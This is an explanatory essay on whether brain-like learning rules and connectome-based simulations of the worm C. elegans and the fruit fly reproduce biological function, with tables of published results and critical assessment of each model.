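Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return connections do not have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. In the example, replacing the 4 with 1 would make the correction smaller but keep its direction, while a negative number would at first push the lower weight the wrong way. In a larger network, the random feedback works if its signal is, on average, within 90° of the one backpropagation would send. The angle starts at about 90° and then shrinks, because the random weights shape the lower connections, which in turn shape how the upper ones learn. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had a 2.1% error rate, against 2.4% for backpropagation.

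This success has been harder to repeat on ImageNet. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a version that sends the output error directly to separate blocks of the network, and proposed an improved variant. The table gives their results, followed by one for another method, predictive coding.

| Learning rule | Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Same network with backpropagation |
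|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 32-layer image network | 44.20% | 69.22% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Small transformer | 0.72% | 73.58% |
| Improved variant | 32-layer image network | 61.28% | 69.22% |
| Improved variant | Small transformer | 66.27% | 73.58% |
| Predictive coding | 10-layer image network | 66.19% | 67.65% |

The improved variant replaces the random weights with a small network for each block, which learns to predict the right answer and supplies the feedback. These networks and the layers inside each block learn by ordinary gradients, so the variant recovers accuracy partly by becoming less biologically plausible. Another variant, which gives every feedback weight the correct sign but not the correct size, comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). A brain using this method would still need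 some way to match the signs.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the next layer's activity, and the network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. An ordinary forward pass makes every error zero. Training then nudges the output towards the right answer, which creates an error at the top, and the other layers adjust their activity until the energy settles. Each connection changes according to the error left in the layer it feeds. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) were the first to train such a network on full-size ImageNet, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. Their best version nudges the output both towards the answer and away from it, then compares the two settled states, which is harder to justify as a model of the brain. In their equations, the errors also travel back through the forward weights, so the weight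 transport problem remains.

Depth has also been an obstacle. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding does badly in deep networks, though modified forms matched backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reached more than 100 layers on simple tasks and names large datasets and language models as the remaining challenge. All these results weaken the argument that a brain could not do anything like backpropagation, but they are not evidence that it does, because none of the experiments measured living synapses.

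### Do trained networks come to resemble the cortex?

A network could still reach the same solutions as a brain by a different learning rule. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of primate vision involved in recognising objects. Networks trained only to classify objects matched the recordings better than a network trained directly to predict them, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. This suggested that the demands of recognising objects had shaped both the networks and the brain.

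Researchers typically show the same images to a monkey and a network, fit a weighted sum of one layer's units to each neuron's responses, and test the fit on images not used in the fitting. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that, after correction for noise, the best layer for each area correlated with the recordings at 0.95 for V4, a middle stage of vision, and 0.88 for IT, a later stage. Earlier layers fitted V4 better and later layers fitted IT better, so the layers followed the same order as the brain areas. Stacking layers is not enough to produce this order. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network with the same design.

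Brain-Score, a public benchmark, combines many such tests. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), it covers V1, V2, V4 and IT, and how closely a model's behaviour matches people's. Linsley and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy matched IT better on this benchmark until accuracy reached about 70%, where models explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models matched IT less well.

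They then tested hundreds of standard image models, using recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes, and saw the same reversal. Of these models, 111 recognised objects as well as people do and four did better. EVA-02, a superhuman model from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. This is probably because the newer models use different evidence from people. Volunteers marked the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and the most accurate models relied on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Training a model to use the marked parts improved its match to the neurons.

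The recent paper *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* also supports the comparison. It trained a network to predict its next input from recent ones, and the network developed responses like those of several visual areas, including sensitivity to overall motion. The network matched recordings from mouse visual cortex more closely than the rival models did. The matches to neurons in all these studies, including the earlier ones, rest on recorded activity. A weighted sum of many units can fit many patterns, so a good fit does not show that the network would respond as the cortex does if someone silenced part of it. The reversal is the more important finding for AGI because it means that image models kept improving after they had stopped becoming more like the brain.

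### Putting the biology back

A spiking network restores spikes and time by using units such as the LIF neuron. These networks are hard to train by gradient descent because a spike is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. Programmers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during the backward pass only. The main attraction of spiking networks is that they can save energy on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons and can stay mostly idle until a spike arrives.

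In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons by gradient descent. Training took about 1.6 times as long as with leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. On tasks such as classifying images and speech, the Hodgkin-Huxley networks generally did as well as LIF networks or better, and they lost less accuracy when the input was noisy. The team also ran about 38,000 of these neurons, with 100 million synapses, on one neuromorphic chip that used as little as 1.98 watts. The tasks were small, and ordinary networks hold the records, so doing better than LIF networks is only a modest achievement.

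In 2025, Yuqi Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a language model with spiking units. They converted an ordinary language model into a spiking one, then trained it further on about 2% of the data that a model usually needs. Its results were comparable to those of open transformer models, though it did not rival the strongest models of its time. It handled very long texts much faster, partly because the team had also simplified the transformer's attention mechanism. This shows that spiking units can carry out a language model's computations, but not that spiking networks learn language as well as ordinary ones, because most of the model's knowledge came from an ordinary network.

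### NeuroAI and the bitter lesson

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that AI still has much to learn from neuroscience. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language came very late. They conclude that the abilities people share with other animals are the foundation of intelligence and the part that AI lacks. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like its living counterpart. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam.

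Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. Those programs then lost to search and learning, general methods that kept improving as computers became cheaper. Sutton advises building in only the methods that let a machine discover things for itself.

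Sutton's examples are mostly researchers' theories about how people think, not circuits found in brains. Some structure borrowed from the brain has also survived. Image networks use convolution, an idea from studies of the visual cortex, to apply the same small filter across a whole picture. But convolution lasted because it made learning more efficient at scale, which is Sutton's criterion. Spikes and local learning rules have not yet met that criterion. Zador and colleagues have a stronger case on movement and energy use, where animals still outperform machines.

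METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models, which are large trained neural networks, succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. These results show that advanced mathematics and programming do not require spikes, varied cell types or a brain's learning rule. But the networks learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, so the results do not show that a machine could have reached this level without brains. They also leave open whether the same approach will produce an animal's skill in moving through the physical world,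 or its ability to learn from a few experiences using little energy.

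## Why is the 302-neuron worm still not fully simulated?

Researchers who want to copy an animal's nervous system turned first to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Its wiring diagram came out in 1986, and an ordinary home computer can run a model of its nervous system. But nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but a modeller also needs to know what each connection does.

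### Why this worm came first

The adult hermaphrodite, which makes both eggs and sperm, has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The same neurons appear in every worm and each has a name, so researchers can combine measurements of one neuron from many animals. The worms are cheap to keep and breed in large numbers. Their bodies are transparent, which lets researchers record and control neurons with light.

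This small nervous system supports a fair range of behaviour. The worm crawls forwards and backwards, follows traces of salt, finds its preferred temperature and has states that resemble sleep. If its food disappears, it first searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. It also learns to approach smells that came with food and to avoid those that came with harm. A complete model would have to reproduce all of this, including the learning.

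John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first diagram of the worm's wiring after 15 years of work. They tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, but it was not powerful enough. So they followed each fibre by hand through printed electron microscope images and marked it with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions.

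The team assembled the diagram from sections of three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male, assuming that all worms have nearly the same wiring. Later teams mapped about ten complete brains from individual worms at five stages of development. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows yet how much these differences matter for a simulation, but the lobster circuits show that averaging them out is risky.

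### What the diagram leaves out

To turn the wiring diagram into equations, a modeller needs to know whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and how strongly. The images used to make the diagram don't show either directly. The size and number of synapses are a rough guide to strength, and the chemicals a neuron makes are a rough guide to whether it excites or inhibits, but both can mislead. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

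The worm's neurons also signal differently from most neurons in a mammal's brain. Biologists think only a few of them fire spikes. The motor neurons seem to lack the sodium channels that produce the rise of a spike in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. They rely on graded signals, so a small change in voltage can have a small effect on the next cell. Maps of the worm's wiring also often miss gap junctions.

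Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signalling molecules, are harder still to map. The worm has more than 300 of them and about 150 kinds of receptor for them. Neurons release many of these peptides outside synapses, and the peptides drift to any cell with the right receptor, so a wiring diagram doesn't show their routes. Their effects can take seconds or hours.

In a 2026 study, Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT followed the neural activity behind a worm's turn, from sensing a smell to reversing, turning and moving off again. MIT News reports that another such chemical, the neuromodulator tyramine, coordinates the whole sequence. When the researchers removed the tyramine that the neuron RIM releases, both the sequence of activity and the worm's navigation were largely disrupted, according to Technology Networks. A model with perfect wiring but no tyramine would presumably fail in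 the same way.

One response is to model the chemical routes alongside the wired connections. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) treats the worm's working connectome as a changing mixture of electrical, synaptic, monoamine (such as tyramine), peptide and hormone layers. The method adds up the strengths along each route between two neurons and keeps only the strongest route. If a route through an intermediate neuron has links of strength 3 and 4, and a direct link has strength 5, the method keeps the indirect route, which totals 7, and ignores the direct one. Under this rule, each of five networks reduced to a handful of dominant feedback loops, some of which biologists already knew. This is encouraging, but finding known loops is an easier test than predicting what a living worm will do.

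### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how neurons affect each other. They bred worms whose neurons each carried one protein that activates the cell in response to light and another that glows more brightly when the cell is active. They held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief pulse of light at a single neuron and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

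Only 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a connection. A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse showed no reliable response, while other pairs responded strongly without one.

A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so comparing synapse counts alone with measured responses is not a fair test. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits, and activated the same neurons in it as in the worm. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have a larger one in the worm. Across all pairs, however, the fit (R²) was below 0, where 1 would be perfect, meaning the simulation did worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

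They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only the connections in the diagram. The match improved but remained poor. So wrong strengths and signs are probably not the only problem. The diagram may also be missing connections, or the simulation's other assumptions, such as how fast neurons respond, could be at fault.

Signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In living worms all three responded strongly. All three carry receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that could not release peptides normally. In 53 pairs of neurons, one neuron responded to the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside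 synapses. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, about as fast as synaptic ones. The wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, so peptides are not the whole explanation.

Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons' activity rises and falls together spontaneously, without stimulation. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation built from the connectome did somewhat better, and a model built from the measured responses did best.

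The measurements have limits too. The worms carried so many added genes that they crawled at 0.02–0.03 millimetres a second instead of the normal 0.15. The researchers activated one neuron at a time, so they could not show how a cell combines several inputs. Wiring may also be more useful in a larger animal than it looks in the worm, since peptides spread by diffusion, which works best over short distances. Randi and colleagues point out that larger brains might limit the speed, strength and reach of these signals.

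### Models built from the parts

Attempts to simulate the worm go back at least to a 1991 model of its crawling. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, has been one of the most comprehensive. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, describe a chain of programs:

1. ChannelWorm supplies equations for ion channels, of the kind that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote.
2. A program called c302 combines them with the connectome to simulate neurons and muscle cells. It can use anything from integrate-and-fire neurons to compartment models.
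3. Sibernetic turns the muscle activity into forces and calculates how the body moves through a fluid or gel, both of which it represents as particles.
4. Validation software compares the movement with videos of real worms.

The first two programs lacked data. Researchers had recorded only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from related channels in other animals. Synapse strengths were also unknown. *c302*, a paper about the second program, describes a 39-neuron network for forward crawling in which every connection has the same weight, however many synapses it contains.

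In the 2018 version, the modellers set the neurons' activity by hand, and the software calculated how the muscles and body would respond. The body sent no signals back to the neurons, so the worm could not back away from an obstacle it touched, as a real one does. The simulated crawling therefore provides evidence for the muscle and body models but hardly any for the wiring. The project planned to add this feedback, and Zanichelli and colleagues described that work as still under way in 2025.

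Computing power does not limit these models. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran a c302 model of all 302 neurons on a single Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. The chip simulated 0.3 seconds of the worm's neural activity in about 0.026 seconds. The standard software took 31 seconds on a low-power graphics computer, about 1,200 times as long.

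The result also shows that speed achieves little with the wrong parameters. The model used LIF neurons, with synapse counts as connection strengths. When Rosen and colleagues stimulated two neurons that sense touch near the tail, only those two fired. An LIF neuron on the chip passes nothing on until it fires, so the signal died out in the cells directly connected to those two. A worm's graded neurons could have passed on a weak signal. Rosen and colleagues checked the chip against the standard simulation, not against a worm. Spike timing matched fairly well, but voltages matched less well, with a correlation of 0.43.

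BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in 2024, adds the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. The simulated worm senses the food concentration around it, its neurons respond, 96 muscles contract, and the body moves to a place with a different concentration, which changes the input. The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra. The simulation simplifies the surrounding fluid so that the body can run in real time at 30 frames a second.

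The *C. elegans* model from Lei Ma's team probably covers less than half of the worm's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in it, and Bossard and colleagues describe it as a sensorimotor circuit, although the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* reports that it simulates all 302. Each of the 136 neurons is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model has 14 types of ion channel.

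The team fitted the model in two stages. It first adjusted single cells to match electrical recordings, but it had these for only five representative neurons, so it gave the others parameters according to their function. It then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, without requiring each synapse to have the sign its transmitter suggests. The team compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in the worms. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the mean squared error was 0.076, which is a typical error of about 0.28. Because the team had tuned the connections to reproduce observed activity, this error reflects how well the model fits more than how well it predicts.

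The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When the team deleted the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the network's activity changed and the worm moved forward less well. This shows that the movement depends on the network, which was not true of OpenWorm's crawling. The deletions are weaker evidence that the worm's particular wiring matters, because deleting all the synapses would disrupt almost any network. A better control would be a network with shuffled connections, fitted in the same way.

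Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used several of the worm's connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output layer. On a set of neuroscience-inspired tasks, randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real wiring. A network with the worm's wiring can also be trained to control the body of a virtual fly. These results show that good performance alone cannot establish that a model has the right connections. They do not show that the wiring is unimportant to the worm, whose tasks are different.

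Other models also link brain and body in both directions. *modWorm*, the software in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, covers the complete connectome and includes feedback from the body's posture. Its simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards in response to neural stimulation or external forces. However, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no simulation of the worm accounted for its neuropeptides.

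### Models built from recordings

In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried modelling the worm's neural activity without the biology of its neurons. They pooled recordings from 284 worms, some moving freely, some held still and some asleep. They trained several kinds of artificial neural network on the first half of the recordings to predict the next reading, and tested them on the second half. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 to 30 readings, or up to roughly 20 seconds.

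For one kind of network, doubling the training data divided the error by about 1.57. Simeon and colleagues used this trend to estimate that predicting 180 readings (about two minutes) instead of 20 would take about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms. The estimate follows if the error has to fall by the same factor as the prediction lengthens. Predicting nine times as far then requires a ninth of the error, which takes just under five doublings of the data. This extends the trend a long way, so the number is only a rough guide.

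The networks have no connectome, senses or body, so they are simulations and not emulations. Other models also let researchers simulate perturbation experiments. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes one that predicts each neuron's activity from the earlier activity of the neurons that connect to it. The researchers activated the neuron AVE in the model and followed its effect on AVA, a cell involved in crawling backwards. Randi and colleagues had seen AVA respond when they activated AVE in living worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* extends the simulated experiment to a core set of neurons that control movement, which allows the results to be compared with Randi's map.

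The table applies the four tests of evidence to the main models.

| Model | Predicts recorded activity | Predicts perturbations | Behaves better than a control | Performs varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (2018) | No, modellers set the activity | No evidence | No, it crawls on hand-set activity | No |
| BAAIWorm | Partly, after fitting | Tried in the model only | Partly, deleting connections impairs it | No, one behaviour |
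| Simeon and colleagues' networks | Yes, for about 20 seconds | No evidence | No body | No |
| Model from Randi and colleagues' measurements | Yes, better than the wiring does | Built from them, one neuron at a time | No body | No |

### The plan to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that a lack of suitable data held OpenWorm back all along. The 37 scientists behind the proposal include Konrad Kording, who later proposed the molecular compiler, and Simeon. They want to measure every neuron's input-output function, a rule that gives the neuron's activity from the activity of all its inputs and the state of the animal. They hope to simulate the worm from these functions, as an engineer can simulate a chip from the behaviour of its transistors.

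Their suggested experiment avoids aiming light at single cells. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-activated switch. Most worms would have one, two or three such neurons, and the 10–15% with none would serve as controls. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms under a microscope, light them all at once and record every neuron about ten times a second, with coloured labels to identify the cells. Afterwards the researchers would physically expand some of the worms and image their wiring and molecules, so that the structural and activity data came from the same animals.

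Haspel and colleagues estimate that one set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to cover all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. But there are about 4.5 million ways to choose three neurons out of 302, and testing one combination per worm would take a single set-up about 90 years. More set-ups would help, but real neurons respond to many inputs at once, so the functions would still rest partly on assumptions about how inputs combine. Paralysis may also affect the results, given how strongly tyramine reorganises activity when a worm turns. Haspel and colleagues propose to check the finished model against recordings of freely moving worms.

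They would judge success by comparing perhaps 1,000 simulated worms with 1,000 real ones. Each simulated worm would get slightly different parameters, drawn from the range found in experiments, and the two groups should react alike to any stimulus and vary by similar amounts. This is a sensible way to deal with differences between individuals. The required behaviours include crawling, feeding, egg laying and mating, but even a successful model would omit learning, the ability that matters most for AGI, because the recordings would last only minutes.

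In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues noted that the group had not published detailed numbers or a funding proposal, and that the worm had no dedicated research organisation. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also treats the input-output map as work still to be done. It adds that existing data on molecules, wiring and activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms. The essay suggests testing any finished model by removing an ion channel from the simulation, removing the same channel from living worms by gene editing, and checking whether the two still behave alike.

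## What does a simulated fruit fly brain reproduce?

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and it can fly, find its way over distances and form long-term memories. Even so, a fly model has passed tests that the worm models failed. Built from little more than a wiring diagram and one fitted number, it correctly predicted most of what happened when researchers switched neurons on or off in living flies. Other groups have since connected similar models to virtual bodies. Those results are harder to interpret, because a virtual fly can walk convincingly even when a worm's network controls it.

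### Maps of the fly's nervous system

Most of these models use FlyWire, a map of one adult female fly's brain built from electron microscope images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the map, which covers 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and research groups and volunteers put about 33 person-years into correcting its mistakes online. Another program predicted the transmitter at each synapse from the images, which narrows one of the gaps in the worm's diagram.

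The map is incomplete. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but proofreaders attached only 44.7% of the receiving ends to a neuron, because they paid less attention to the fine twigs where most of those ends sit. The map is therefore more reliable for connections that contain many synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore any connection with fewer than five. The images are also too coarse to show gap junctions.

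Strong connections seem to be similar from fly to fly. An earlier map of about half of another female's brain largely matched FlyWire in its strong connections and in the number of cells of each type. The mushroom body, a region that flies need to learn about smells, is an exception because the wiring of its main neurons varies a lot.

The FlyWire map stops at the neck, through which about 1,300 descending neurons carry the brain's commands to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which controls the legs. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of a male's brain and cord, joined through an intact neck. It has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain,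 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections. Just under 5% of the male brain's neurons exist only in males or differ between the sexes, and few of these are sensory or motor neurons, so a model of a female's reflexes should apply to males too.

### A whole brain with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned 127,400 neurons from an early release of FlyWire into a simulation, using four rules:

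1. Every neuron is the same LIF unit. It rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV, and then stays at rest for 2.2 ms.
2. A neuron is inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses appear to use the transmitters GABA or glutamate. Otherwise it is excitatory.
3. The weight of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 mV, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory.
4. When a neuron fires, its targets receive this weight as input 1.8 ms later.

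Between spikes, each neuron follows

20 dV/dt = −V + g

5 dg/dt = −g

V is the voltage above rest and g is the recent synaptic input, both in millivolts, with time in milliseconds. A spike that arrives through n synapses adds 0.275n to g, and V peaks at about 16% of that amount roughly 9 ms later. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so reaching it from rest takes a jump in g of about 44 mV, or about 160 synapses at once. A typical connection has fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron in the model usually fires only if many others have just fired.

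Shiu and colleagues took every value except the 0.275 mV from earlier measurements and models. They set that one by simulating the taste of sugar. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, the rostrum. The team drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second and chose the value that made MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum. MN9's response to sugar was therefore used to fit the model, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

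As a control, they shuffled the connection weights at random while keeping their overall distribution. MN9 fired in all 100 simulations with the real weights but in only one of 100 with shuffled weights. The comparison is slightly biased towards the real wiring because the team tuned the 0.275 mV value on it, but tuning one number is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Each experiment starts with the simulated brain silent. The researchers make chosen neurons fire at a set rate for one second, repeat this 30 times and see which other neurons respond. They can also silence a neuron by removing all its output. Simulating one second of activity takes about five minutes on one processor thread, so computing power is not an obstacle here either. To check the predictions, the researchers bred flies in which light switches one type of neuron on or off. The table shows the main results for feeding.

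| Test in living flies | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which of 10 cell types known to respond to sugar do so? | 10 |
| Which of the same 10 extend the proboscis when active? | 8 |
| Which of 106 cell types in the feeding region lift the rostrum when active? | 101 |
| Which of 11 cell types weaken the response to water when silenced? | 9 |

Of the 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure overstates the model's success, because most of the 106 cell types in the largest test do not move the rostrum. Only 14 lifted it, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87% on that test. Without that test, the accuracy is 84%. A better measure of success is that 10 of the 11 cell types the model identified as able to lift the rostrum did so.

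The most impressive results were unexpected. For example, one group of taste neurons, labelled by the receptor Ir94e, had seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the simulation these neurons inhibited MN9. They couldn't stop MN9 from responding to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Experiments with living flies confirmed both results. Switching on the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but did not stop them extending it to strong sugar water. Switching on the bitter neurons stopped both responses.

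The team also tested the model on a circuit they had not used to set its one free parameter. Flies groom their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses, so the wiring diagram alone suggests that both should activate it. The simulation predicted that only the group with 103 would, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. The model suggests that the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

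These results seem to conflict with those from the worm, where Randi and colleagues found that a simulation built from the connectome predicted measured responses worse than guessing the average. The results differ partly because the fly tests were easier. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they measured. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from a sense to a movement, and they warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Most of the worm's neurons also signal in a graded way, so an all-or-nothing spiking model fits them less well.

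### Where the fly model goes wrong

The biggest simplification is that the model's neurons are silent at rest, whereas many real neurons are always somewhat active. An inhibitory neuron can't quieten a cell that is already silent, which probably explains the model's failure with a cell type called Phantom. Phantom inhibits a neuron named Scapula, which inhibits another, Roundup, which drives MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps by stopping Scapula from inhibiting Roundup. In the simulation, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

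Another failure involves neuropeptides. The model predicted no important role in feeding for a cell type called Usnea, but silencing Usnea in living flies impairs their response to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with peptides. When they reduced the activity of a peptide-processing gene in these cells alone, they saw the same impairment.

The model also has no gap junctions, no learning, and no hunger or thirst to change how it responds to a taste. It comes close to the minimal brain emulation of Zanichelli and colleagues, but it lacks the distinct cell types they require, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

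Whether a connection excites or inhibits matters more than its exact strength. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered the 0.275 mV by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88% and 85%. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain.

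### Training a network that has the fly's wiring

Unknown values can be filled in using knowledge of what a circuit does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to motion vision, one of the best-studied functions of the fly's brain. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections taken from maps of the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye. Its neurons produce graded signals rather than spikes, as many in the early visual system do.

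The connectome fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, and data on transmitters and receptors fixed whether each connection excites or inhibits. Cells of the same type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, and each pair of connected types shared one value for the strength of a synapse. That left Lappalainen and colleagues with 734 parameters to estimate. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

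The numbers came from training the network by backpropagation to estimate optic flow from video. Optic flow is the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. A small decoding network turned the neurons' activity into the estimate, but it received that activity only one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the fly's wiring had to make that comparison.

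The team trained 50 networks from different starting values and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The training used no recordings of neural activity. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or to darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer is known. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells feeding them are not.

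Predicting neural activity well required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the full connectome but random values for the other parameters predicted the preference for light or dark well but the sensitivity to direction badly. Trained networks given only information about which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly overall. The fly model's match with the brain is stronger evidence than the match between image networks and the monkey's visual cortex, because every unit stands for a particular cell and its predictions need no fitting.

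Training did not always find the right mechanism, however. The cell type T4c responds to upward motion in living flies. In some of the 50 networks it preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), in others it preferred downward motion (5.316), and in others it had no preference (5.357). Networks with the wrong response therefore did almost as well as those with the right one. As with the lobster circuits, several sets of parameters can produce good performance. A single measurement could narrow them down, because the networks with the correct T4c response also had the correct responses in two types of cell that feed it.

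Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works because each neuron connects to only a few others. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, treating the wiring as known and the connection strengths as unknown. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of the reconstructed neurons correlated with the originals at 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38. Adding a rough estimate of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density tested.

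The fly's real visual system does much more than detect motion, and the method requires someone to specify the task first. This can be done for a motion detector, but it would be much harder for the parts of a brain that handle whatever problem comes up, and those parts matter most for AGI.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, but also mentioned that the scan had not included the body's motor neurons and that the fly could not form long-term memories. No one had measured how accurately the virtual fly behaves. The announcement did not explain the accuracy figure, but it matches the 91% that Shiu and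 colleagues reported for their brain model, which had no body.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The team, which included Shiu, had combined existing parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The body has 87 joints, and a physics program calculates the forces on it and its contact with the ground. It also has simulated eyes and a sense of smell, and comes with ready-made controllers that move the legs.

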